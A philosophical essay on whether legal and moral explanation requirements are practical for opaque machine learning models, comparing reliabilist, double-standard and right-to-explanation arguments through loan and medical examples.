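# Are explanation requirements impractical for complex machine learning models? The objections and philosophers' replies

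## What an explanation requirement asks of a complex model

A bank uses a computer model to decide on a woman's loan application and refuses it, and she asks why. Her question is partly about the model and partly about the bank's reliance on it. An explanation requirement is a legal or moral rule that somebody must answer her. If the rule entitles her to an answer because she is the person the decision is about (the decision subject), it is a right to explanation. European data-protection law and US lending rules both impose duties of roughly this kind. Critics say that nobody can sensibly meet such duties when the model is a large neural network. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as an answer.

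### From a scorecard to a deep network

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The bank's engineers take records of past loans that show who repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs fit the records well. Then they fix the parameters and use the formula on new applications.

Some of these formulas are small enough to read. Suppose the bank's formula gives one point for every $1,000 of yearly income and subtracts ten for each missed payment, and the bank lends at 30 points or more. The applicant earns $45,000 and has missed two payments, so she scores 25. Anyone can see why she was refused, and that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Such a model is called inherently interpretable because its own workings can serve as the explanation. The standard examples are short scorecards and small decision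 trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton 2016) cites a company report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for building its credit models on a formula of this general type.

But a model is easy to follow because it is small, not because it uses a particular type of formula. Lipton points out that a weighted sum over a huge number of inputs, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. In his example, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age or weak immunity.

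Each unit in a deep neural network works much like the scorecard. It multiplies some incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. But a network has very many units, arranged in layers, and the results of one layer are the inputs of the next. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, puts the largest networks at a trillion parameters. Someone who checked one multiplication per parameter, at one a second without stopping, would need more than 31,000 years for a network of that size.

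A lender's network would probably be far smaller. If it had a million parameters, a determined auditor could do the same job in under twelve days, but she would still not know why the bank refused the loan. She would have a million lines of the form "multiply by 0.37", and nothing in the application corresponds to the 0.37. The scorecard's "minus ten" refers to missed payments, but, as Buijsman notes, nobody has assigned the network's individual calculations a meaning that a person could easily understand. The training procedure set them all together, and only for their joint effect on the output.

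A model is opaque when people cannot account for its outputs even with full access to its code and parameters. Philosophical discussion of opacity goes back to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque to her if she could never know all of this, given the sort of creature she is. In an example he borrows from the physicist Steven Weinberg, a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a "mountain of computer tape", and you would have no idea where in it to look for turbulence or temperature.

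Humphreys attributed opacity largely to speed and complexity. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks speed is a distraction, since anybody can read the logs after a fast program has finished. She thinks the deeper problem is that an observer could trace every unit's response and still not know how much each contributed to the result. She quotes the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions at once and human-scale reasoning.

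Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, puts time back into the definition of opacity. On this definition, the steps from input to output are opaque if the responsible person cannot survey them in time for them to be of use. This seems right for the loan case, because an explanation of the refusal that arrives in three years is of little use to someone buying a house. Philosophers also disagree about whether opacity is always relative to someone's limits. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not arise from the limitations of the person trying to understand. If so, better training for auditors will not remove all of it.

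### Opacity is not secrecy

A bank may also withhold its model as a trade secret, or publish it in a form that only specialists can read. Creel, like most philosophers writing on the subject, sets both cases aside because disclosure or education would fix them. A system that is opaque in her sense is opaque even to the skilled people who built it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) make the related complaint that supporters of transparency as a political ideal sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

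A bank can disclose everything about a model without explaining its decisions, but people less often notice that it can sometimes explain a fair amount while disclosing almost nothing. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, describes how an outsider could find out whether race affected a loan decision. The outsider submits the same application again with only the race changed and sees whether the output changes. The bank need not reveal anything about the inside of the model. The test is less simple than it sounds because, as the report concedes, a model can reconstruct a sensitive trait from other data, such as shopping patterns, so leaving race off the form proves little.

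### Three things one might know about the system

Creel argues that "transparency" covers three separate kinds of knowledge.

- Functional transparency is knowing the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. For the bank, this means knowing what combinations of income, debt and payment history lead to refusal.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the rule. For the bank, this means knowing which parts of the program compute what, and how they fit together.
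- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware. For the applicant, this might mean knowing whether the program read her credit file or that of someone with the same name.

A person can have any one of these without the others. The engineers of a deep network understand the training procedure, since they chose it, and they can read the code. They don't understand the rule that training produced, so they lack functional transparency. But many errors in a decision don't come from the rule. If the program read the wrong file, the applicant can have the decision overturned without anyone understanding what any unit of the network does.

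Creel gives the example of an image recognition network that could identify dumbbells. When Google researchers generated pictures of what the network responded to under that label, the dumbbells had forearms attached, most likely because the training photographs showed people lifting them. The researchers did not need to trace the network's calculation to work this out or to see how different photographs could correct it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, and she concludes more generally that one form of transparency can be enough for a particular goal even if full transparency is out of reach. But she is mostly concerned with scientists and engineers, and it may not be possible to turn what satisfies a physicist into something a loan applicant can use.

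### Who asks, about what, and why

The requirement that a model be explainable is vague. It doesn't specify who gets the explanation, whether the explanation covers one decision, the model, or the whole procedure around the model, or what the recipient is supposed to do with the explanation.

The applicant cares about one decision. She may want to contest it, in which case, as Lipton observes, the explanation has to contain claims that could turn out to be false, and there has to be some way to change the decision if they are. Or she may want to plan, in which case she needs to know what would have to be different next time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. All three questions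 are about how inputs relate to output, and answering them doesn't require tracing, in their phrase, "the flow of bits" through the system.

The user of a model, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide instead when to overrule it. Lipton retells a well-known case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had kept their death rate down. Here the user needs to know how the model behaves in general and where its data came from. An accurate explanation of one patient's score, such as "asthma lowered it", would help only if the doctor found it odd enough to investigate.

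The regulator may have no interest in this applicant. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate. "You missed two payments" could be a good answer for the applicant, but the regulator couldn't learn from it whether the bank treats one group worse than another across fifty thousand applications.

Drawing on US law and everyday norms, the same report finds that people usually expect an explanation only when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. Practice is inconsistent, though. An American judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness.

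### Four objections and three replies

Critics of explanation requirements tend to run several complaints together, and it helps to pull them apart.

- Explanations are impossible to give. The network's calculation has no description of a size that a person could take in, so anything short enough to read must be about something else. Humphreys drew a conclusion of this sort for simulations in 2004, when he wrote, in a passage that Creel quotes and rejects, that where opacity is ineliminable science must give up insisting on transparency.
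- Explanations cost too much accuracy. A lender or hospital could always switch to a model that people can read, but it might then make more mistakes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who favour explanation on the whole, accept that a requirement might lead developers to reject a better solution because nobody can reduce it to a handful of factors. Lipton worries that doctors' trust in readable models might come at the expense of better health care later on.
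- Explanations do not help. The recipient may be unable to use a correct one, and a merely plausible one can do harm. Lipton compares selective colleges that credit "leadership" or "originality" for admissions decisions that in fact often disguise discrimination, and he fears that developers could, deliberately or not, optimise software to produce the same kind of story.
- Explanation requirements impose a double standard. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's neurons either. The essay *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) remarks that human minds are often opaque to each other in just Humphreys's sense, and sometimes to themselves. People do give reasons when someone asks, but psychologists have long found these after-the-fact reasons unreliable.

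The objections are somewhat in tension with one another. Someone who says that explanations reduce accuracy concedes that explanations are possible. The double-standard objection is compatible with a fairly demanding rule, provided that the rule applies to everyone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues draw that conclusion, arguing that for now AI systems should meet about the same standard that the law sets for people. They add that a person can usually come up with reasons when a lawsuit arrives, whereas engineers have to decide in advance what a system will record.

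Defenders of explanation have three main replies. The first is that an explanation can be partial, leaving out or simplifying much of the process, as long as it gets right what matters for the purpose at hand. The second is that the bank can give a proxy explanation, which uses something simpler than the model itself. The third is that the bank can give an institutional explanation of why it built, tested and uses the model as it does, instead of explaining the model's inner workings.

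Most of the technical work is on proxy explanations. A proxy explanation may be a surrogate model (a simple model that imitates the complex one), a feature attribution (a list of numbers for how much each input contributed) or a counterfactual explanation (a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change). These explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact. LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case and reports the few inputs that count most. Creel stresses that the original model contains no such sum, though she still thinks the result can be informative about the decision. The value of a proxy explanation therefore depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model does. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would have regulators treat the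 explanation system as a separate product and measure how often it agrees with the model, including when the inputs change slightly. A rule could then require explanations only in some share of cases or in certain contexts.

The four objections call for different kinds of evidence. Some of the questions they raise are largely philosophical: whether machines face a double standard, whether a good track record could take the place of reasons, whether a right to explanation is worth the burdens it imposes, and how much an explanation may leave out. These come first because nobody can test whether explanations succeed without some view of what they are for. The claim that explanation is impossible can be examined through mathematical proof and through tests that compare explanations with the models they describe. To find out how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models, researchers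 have to run readable and opaque models on the same data and count the errors. To find out whether explanations help, they have to give them to people and observe what those people do. The records of courts, lenders and other institutions come after that, because explanation requirements have been in force there long enough to see what they produce.

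## Arguments that reliability is enough without explanation

The bank might answer the refused applicant with test results showing that its model predicts repayment better than its loan officers do. Some philosophers think this answer is enough. They are reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. Most people trust a thermometer on this basis, without knowing how it works.

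Reliabilists have argued mainly about medicine. This helps their case because a doctor can often find out later whether a diagnosis was correct, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating the view for medical AI, in 2019. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

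1. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies a patient's mood.
2. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, a tested result is better evidence than the theory that is supposed to explain it. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.
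3. A trained model picks up associations in data, and these may not be causes. So a doctor who can read the model still doesn't know what would happen if she intervened, though she may be tempted to think she does.
4. A less accurate model misses diseases and sends healthy people for tests they don't need.

London concludes that ranking explainability above accuracy harms patients. He argues that hospitals should treat a model much like a new drug, testing it, preferably in a randomised trial, and then using it only for the purpose for which it passed.

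London limits this argument to fields where "our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking" (quoted in Buijsman, *Accuracy is not all you need!*, 2026). He does not object to expecting an engineer to explain why a bridge will stand. The fourth premise also matters only where the readable model is less accurate, and Buijsman cites several comparisons that found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy.

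London thinks the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk correctly predicted who would die given the usual care. In his view, the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care, a purpose for which nobody had tested it. This seems correct, but the model would have done well in an ordinary accuracy test on hospital records, so somebody still had to notice that the records hid the effect of the treatment. A trial that followed patients after the hospital began using the model could also have revealed the problem, but only after some asthma patients had gone without intensive care.

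Grote objects that the comparison with drugs fails when a model is used somewhere new. If a drug trial includes the right mix of patients, doctors can often assume that the effect will be similar elsewhere, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because that hospital labels its data differently or uses other cameras. Grote mentions a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. He also cites models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, many of which turned out to rely on features such as text markers on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

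*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) argues that algorithms differ from aspirin in two further ways. Many algorithms change as they receive new data, whereas aspirin's mechanism stays the same. How an algorithm works also depends on the people who build it, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature. Nobody chose to be ignorant about aspirin, but a hospital that buys an opaque model could perhaps have bought a different one.

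A reliabilist can accept most of this and ask for more testing, at each hospital and again every year or so. That seems to me the natural reply, and the testing takes less work than it sounds if the hospital already records outcomes. But it means that passing a trial gives much weaker assurance about a model than about a drug.

### What makes an algorithm trustworthy

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to supply the theory of knowledge behind London's policy for doctors. They call this theory computational reliabilism. Their example is dose-AI, a program that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. They hold that medical staff are still justified in believing that a dose is right, because it came from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

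Staff need some grounds for thinking that dose-AI is such a process. Durán and Jongsma take four "reliability indicators" from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation. Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. They check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it, such as a poor simplification.
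- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, including the methods by which people designed, coded and ran such programs.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists evaluate the program and its results, and in medicine they are often the final authority.

This requires more than a high score on a technical test. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well, but it would fail on the fourth indicator because experts know that face shape does not reliably indicate criminality.

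The formal definition is less demanding. In symbols, it amounts to

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that was lucky so far).

Grote objects that this standard is too low. If the old program was right 55% of the time, a new one that is right 60% of the time might count as reliable by comparison, even though neither is accurate enough to calculate chemotherapy doses. He also finds the four indicators too vague to apply, because they include no procedures for medical models and no minimum levels of accuracy or robustness.

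In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that they never meant their list of indicators to be complete. Developers can add others, such as a measure of how uncertain the program is about each result, and the degree of trust depends on how well the program does on each. This makes the theory more plausible, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because she now has four or more indicators with no ranking among them and no pass mark.

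Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency instead of reliability. Suppose a hospital has an opaque program that classifies skin cancers, and it buys a second program to explain the first in terms of the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor sees a heat map or a decision tree, but she has no more insight into how the second program produced it than she had into the workings of the first. If she needs a third program to check the second, she has started a regress.

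This is a good objection to anyone who takes a heat map at face value, but it doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models, which need no second program. The doctor can also trust the explaining program without seeing inside it if someone checks how often its explanations correctly predict what the first program will do. That check is a test of reliability, so a reliabilist can hardly reject it. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as a further indicator of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary. Véliz and colleagues observe that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that computational reliabilism can do without transparency.

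Véliz and colleagues argue that a reliable program can become unreliable over time and that doctors would struggle to notice. Suppose a program diagnoses how severe a patient's cancer is, and when a scan is unclear it leans towards "severe" for patients who live near a toxic factory. This is right at first, but five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The program still leans towards "severe", and some patients have surgery they don't need. Doctors will struggle to notice the error because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can see whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would expose the error, and that the four indicators would not. This may underestimate the indicators, since validation could include a trial. If they are right, though, their argument favours London's version of reliabilism over Durán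 and Jongsma's.

Durán and Jongsma argue that computational reliabilism can justify believing a program's output but does not, by itself, justify acting on it. They imagine a program that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the program raises an alarm. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects. Both groups trust the program and put safety first, yet they act differently, so doctors and patients still have plenty to discuss. Véliz and colleagues reply that some of these value judgements may already be built into the program, where the patient can't examine them. For example, a program might recommend chemotherapy on the assumption that the patient would accept a lot of pain for a few more months of life.

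### Getting the benefits of explanation in other ways

Another way to resist the requirement is to ask what people want explanations for and look for a substitute. The philosopher Maya Krishnan took this approach in 2020. She first argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical feature provides it. She then discussed three problems that explanations are supposed to solve, which Buijsman summarises.

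The justification problem is that a decision-maker needs grounds for accepting the model's output. Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer that a good enough track record provides those grounds.

The non-discrimination problem is that people may need explanations to discover and prevent bias. Krishnan replies that a regulator can find bias by looking at the distribution of outcomes, such as the share of applicants in each group who get a loan, and that engineers can reduce bias with methods that don't require anyone to understand the model. This is persuasive about detection, but whether a gap between groups is wrongful may depend on what produces it. If one group has lower approval rates because its members have more unpaid debt, a lender and a regulator might disagree about whether that is discrimination, and they couldn't settle it by looking at the distribution of outcomes. They could learn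 more by varying the inputs and observing the output, but that would already go some way towards explaining the model.

The reconciliation problem arises when a doctor's judgement conflicts with a model's output. Krishnan suggests that it's enough for the doctor to know which features the model used. If the patient's recent blood test wasn't among them, she has a reason to prefer her own judgement. Buijsman doubts that this is enough, because in experiments, showing people scores for the importance of each feature helped them use the model little or no better. The blood test example is somewhat different, since it concerns which information the model had, not how much weight it gave each item. I think Krishnan's suggestion works in that case, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the model have the same information and their conclusions still differ.

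All three of the problems she describes concern people who use or supervise the model, rather than the applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that there should be no rule that AI must be explainable, but for a different reason. He thinks the requirement should apply to particular actions that hurt someone, not to the machine itself. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but lets it go when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be silly to require that children be explainable in general. The same goes for machines, since nobody is harmed if a program can't explain a move in the board game Go.

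Robbins also gives examples from higher-stakes settings. One program listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator if the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks we should judge it on accuracy alone, since at worst it misses a case the operator might have missed anyway. He acknowledges in a note that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program alerts them, which would be a harm. Another program classifies moles as malignant or not, and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. Dermatologists can't fully articulate what a malignant mole looks like either. The program did worse on dark skin, but Robbins regards this as a performance failure that an explanation of its reasons would not have fixed.

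A refused loan, by contrast, harms someone, so Robbins says it needs an explanation and a bank shouldn't leave the decision to an opaque model at all. He differs from the reliabilists here, since a more reliable model would not change his mind.

He also does not think the bank can solve this problem by making its model explainable, because of the catch mentioned in his title. An explanation is useful only if somebody can check whether the considerations in it are acceptable, and to do this she must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

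I don't find the catch convincing. A bank can know that income, debt and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how many points to subtract for a missed payment. It might reasonably want to learn the weights from its records, and the result could be a scorecard that anyone can read. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a full list of good ones. A bank that discovered its model was rejecting short people would know something was wrong, even if it had never thought about height. Robbins half-concedes this when he imagines a diagnostic program that relies on a specific eye colour. Doctors couldn't tell at once whether that was a good reason, but they could test it. He says they could then put eye colour into a conventional program, which is true, but they would have needed the explanation first.

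### The choice between two surgeons

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, described a choice that shows the appeal of reliabilism. A cancer patient can be treated by an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works, or by a human surgeon who cures 80% and can explain. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

The machine would cure a hundred more patients in every thousand. Most people who accept these numbers would choose the machine, and a law that stopped them would be hard to justify. But this argument depends heavily on accepting the numbers.

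For one thing, the cure rates are averages. Suppose that nine patients in ten have a common form of the cancer and the rest have a rare one. The machine cures 95% of the common cases and 45% of the rare ones, which comes to 90% overall (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90). The human surgeon cures 80% of both. A patient with the rare form who chooses the machine for its 90% cure rate lowers her chance of a cure from 80% to 45%. A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should publish separate cure rates, which requires no explanation of the machine. That is right if somebody has already thought of dividing the patients in this way. Otherwise, an account of what the machine responds to might suggest the division.

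Robbins raises another difficulty with his own surgeon example. The best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. A nurse asks why, and someone tells her that it must have been a good decision because the best surgeon made it. This doesn't answer her question. A record of success supports confidence before the operation, but it does very little to justify an act that already looks like a mistake. A patient choosing a surgeon can use that record, but the woman who has just been refused a loan is asking about a decision that already looks to her like a mistake.

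The human surgeon's advantage is also less clear than the question implies. She can't describe the brain processes that guide her hand. She can explain why she recommends surgery over waiting and what the risks are, which patients need to know before they consent, but a doctor could tell them the same about an operation that the machine performs. Durán and Jongsma argue more generally that a doctor has to be able to explain what a treatment would mean for the patient, and can do so without explaining the algorithm.

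Finally, the AI surgeon is meant to achieve what the patient wants. A bank wants to avoid bad loans, and it may do very well with a model that wrongly refuses many applicants. Even if we know that the model is 90% accurate, we may not know who bears the errors. The patient can also choose a surgeon, whereas the applicant has no say in which model the bank uses. So someone could sensibly let the AI surgeon operate and still support a right to explanation for loan decisions.

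### Whether people are just as opaque

John Zerilli and his co-authors gave the double-standard argument its best-known form. According to Durán and Jongsma, they reject the assumptions that AI has to meet a higher standard of transparency than people ordinarily do and that outsiders can effectively inspect human decisions. When a loan officer explains a refusal, she gives reasons after the event that are incomplete at best, and courts and customers mostly accept them. If such reasons are good enough from her, it seems arbitrary to reject similar ones from a machine.

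The argument is compatible with a demanding rule that also covers loan officers. It rules out asking for a full causal account from the machine but only a sentence or two from the officer, unless there is some relevant difference between them.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think that machines need to be explained in more depth than human decision-makers. According to Grote's short summary, they argue that when a technical system malfunctions, the fault lies in people's poor design choices, and somebody must be able to examine the technical details to fix it. A human loan officer wasn't designed, and if she makes a mistake, her manager can talk to her or retrain her without knowing how her brain works. This is a reason to give engineers and auditors a deeper explanation of the machine than anyone needs of the officer. It is less clearly a reason to give one to loan applicants, since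 they won't be repairing the system.

Uwe Peters offers a different reply, based on how giving reasons affects the person who gives them. People who explain a decision often then regulate themselves so that their later conduct fits the explanation. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused his application because of two missed payments, when in fact she was just tired. She has now committed herself, and when the next applicant has two missed payments, she will feel some pressure to refuse him as well or say how his case differs. Her explanation becomes more accurate because she gave it. A program that generates explanations for a neural network doesn't change how the network processes the next application. Peters worries that people who hear reasons from a machine will assume the commitment that normally comes with them.

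I think Peters identifies a real difference, but its size is an empirical question. A loan officer can cite missed payments all year while refusing people because of their accents. The pressure to be consistent probably works best when others keep track of the decisions, as colleagues and appeal courts do with judges.

In other respects, the machine is easier to examine than the officer. An auditor can submit the same application to it a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas an officer would soon notice the repetition. The bank can also keep an exact copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision. But human mistakes are mostly of kinds that other people expect. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, so that cars slowed down on the motorway. Few passengers would expect even a tired driver to make that mistake. A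 fault in the model also affects everyone who applies to the bank, while an officer's odd habit affects only her own customers.

So human and machine opacity differ, but not all of the differences favour the human. They suggest different standards for different purposes, a weaker conclusion than either side usually wants.

### Accurate models and accurate decisions

Buijsman tries to beat the reliabilists on their own ground. He reads them as relying on what the political philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a fair procedure, on this view, because it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even though it sometimes fails. If good outcomes are what justify a procedure, then a more accurate model seems to be better justified. (This is Buijsman's reconstruction. It fits London better than it fits Durán and Jongsma, who deny that a reliable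 result is enough to justify acting on it.)

Buijsman replies that the final decision is what matters, and in high-stakes settings a person usually stands between the model and that decision. In a made-up case, a model judges 90 of every 100 loan applications correctly, and a loan officer working alone judges 80 correctly. The bank lets her overrule the model, and she does so 20 times. If she can't tell when the model is wrong, she will reverse about 18 good decisions and correct about 2 bad ones. That leaves about 74 correct decisions, fewer than she made alone. He cites experiments in which people ignored accurate models and others in which they followed bad advice, so the general worry is realistic.

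An explanation might help the officer see which outputs to overrule. Buijsman admits there is little evidence that it does, and the usual explanation methods have made little difference. He infers that these methods fail to produce understanding, so we can learn little from the studies about what real understanding would do. Participants were also no better at predicting what the model would do next, which supports him. But his claim risks becoming untestable if every explanation that doesn't help is then judged not to be a proper one. He also cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a specific task did improve performance, and these are better evidence.

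His other argument concerns what happens after a mistake. Suppose the applicant missed her two payments because she was in hospital. She accepts that the bank's data are correct but objects to its treating those payments like any other missed payments. She can't make this objection unless she knows that missed payments were what counted against her. Buijsman says that access to the data and to performance figures is "simply not enough" when someone objects to the reasoning. He considers a proposal by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer that would let people suggest an alternative rule for the bank to test against its own. He thinks this is a problem with an opaque model because nobody is sure where the current cutoff between approval and refusal lies. The applicant could show that some other system would have given her the loan, but that wouldn't establish that the other system is better.

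Successful complaints should also improve the procedure over time, because the bank can correct whatever went wrong. Buijsman is more cautious about this. Engineers can sometimes guess the cause of an error from the pattern of outputs, as they could with the moon, but even when they know the cause, they often can't do much except retrain the model on more data. He grants that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, although he sees some promise in recent work on changing specific parts of a network.

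A reliabilist has a fairly good answer to all this. The bank should compare officers who have the model with officers who don't, rather than test the model by itself, and count mistakes in the final decisions, including those the bank corrects on appeal. London had already asked for trials that measure patients' health, and Durán and Jongsma, in their response to critics, say that medical AI should be understood as a system of people and technology. If explanations reduce the number of mistakes, such a trial will show it, and a reliabilist will have good reason to want them. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results after all the difficulties with reliance and correction, there is no argument from outcomes for replacing it with an explainable but less accurate process. He would prefer to give opaque models a role further from the final decision than to ban them.

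The appeal to reliability works less well for lending than for medicine. To count its wrongful refusals, a bank would have to lend to some of the people it wants to refuse and see whether they repay. It could do this on a small scale, but until it does, its claim to be reliable rests mainly on the repayment records of applicants it accepted. A reliabilist also has no answer for an applicant who believes the bank's figures, agrees that no other procedure would make fewer mistakes, and still thinks the bank owes her a reason.

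## Arguments over whether a right to explanation costs too much

Someone who accepts that the bank's model makes fewer mistakes than any alternative may still think the bank owes her a reason. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that it does, as long as the duty to give reasons isn't too burdensome. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions:

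1. It protects an interest that is morally weighty, that many people share and that is under threat.
2. The protection is necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would.
3. The cost is tolerable.

The cost is "tolerable" in this sense if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement, so we have to compare people's complaints with and without the right. On Scanlon's view, small burdens on many people don't simply add up until they outweigh a serious complaint. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year and its staff spend half an hour explaining each refusal. At $60 an hour that comes to $600,000, or $20 for each of the 30,000 people it lends to. A borrower could hardly object to paying $20 when refused applicants would otherwise have to guess what they did wrong. But if the right forces the bank to use a worse model, some people will lose a loan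 altogether, and their complaint is much more serious.

### The interest in informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who is tried and executed without ever learning the charge or the rules. Her real-life example is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C. The city fired some of Bax's colleagues based on scores from a complex, proprietary model, and they couldn't find anyone to explain why.

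These people lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is a cluster of abilities. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under (representation), plan their lives around those rules (agency), and get mistakes corrected when somebody misapplies them (accountability). The abilities support one another. For example, it makes little sense to spend three years qualifying for something if the institution can wrongly turn you down and you can't get the decision corrected.

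She thinks we have this interest only in hierarchies that we can't reasonably avoid, either because they can coerce us or because they distribute goods that are too important to do without. A bank qualifies if ordinary life plans require credit. Those at the top have authority over people whose circumstances they only partly know, and they can abuse that authority or make mistakes. The argument isn't specific to computers and also applies to opaque human bureaucracies, like those in Kafka's fiction.

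To show that explanations are necessary, Vredenburgh has to show that evidence of wrongdoing alone wouldn't do as well. She discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the federal agency that deals with job discrimination. The father needed only this evidence, not an explanation, to make the complaint, but he was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would have done nothing, because a non-expert can't easily see what might be wrong with using a particular test. She says the same of employers who use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. An applicant may learn that she was rejected because of her credit score without knowing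 what it was supposed to indicate, or that it's probably a poor indicator.

She has two kinds of explanation in mind. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, or the reasons why it was right to apply the rule in this case. People need this to contest a decision or comment on a proposed rule. A causal explanation states the rule and what tends to produce the result it rewards. People need this to plan. For example, if the bank favours people with a low ratio of debt to income, the applicant needs to know about that preference and what sort of thing helps people repay.

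Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers facts about loan repayment, not the motives behind a decision or the causal history of one particular refusal, so it is quite different from a right to a counterfactual explanation of the model's output. She prefers facts about repayment to facts about the model because applicants who learn only what the model rewards may acquire the indicator without becoming any more likely to repay. However, her version works only where the model roughly tracks the causes of repayment. If a bank's model relies heavily on how long people have lived at one address, an applicant who pays off her debts and then moves house may have followed the advice in the explanation and still be refused.

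### Cheap explanations and useful ones

Vredenburgh thinks the most serious difficulty for a right to explanation is that explanations seem to be either cheap but ineffective or effective but too expensive. An explanation has to be true, and the person who receives it has to understand it. A simple one may leave out what she needs, while a detailed one may be useful only to experts and people who can afford to hire them. A bank could avoid this problem by tailoring each explanation to the individual, but it would then have to collect extensive data about her, document the details of every decision, and pay someone to turn all this into something she can understand.

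In reply, she proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and providing free help in using it. A bank with an opaque network can keep using it to make decisions and explain them with a simpler set of rules that approximates the network. Whether such approximations are good explanations is a large, separate question. She points out that organisations already work this way. Their officials use rules of thumb when a case is unclear, but the official rules still explain most of what they do. She also argues that the cost is tolerable because several legal systems already impose duties to give reasons, although this shows only that organisations can afford explanations of the quality those laws require.

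General rules can be enough to expose a particular error, as she says happened when people challenged automated welfare debts in Australia. Where they aren't enough, she would demand a fuller justification once there is evidence of unfairness, such as a suspicious hiring pattern, rather than for every decision in advance.

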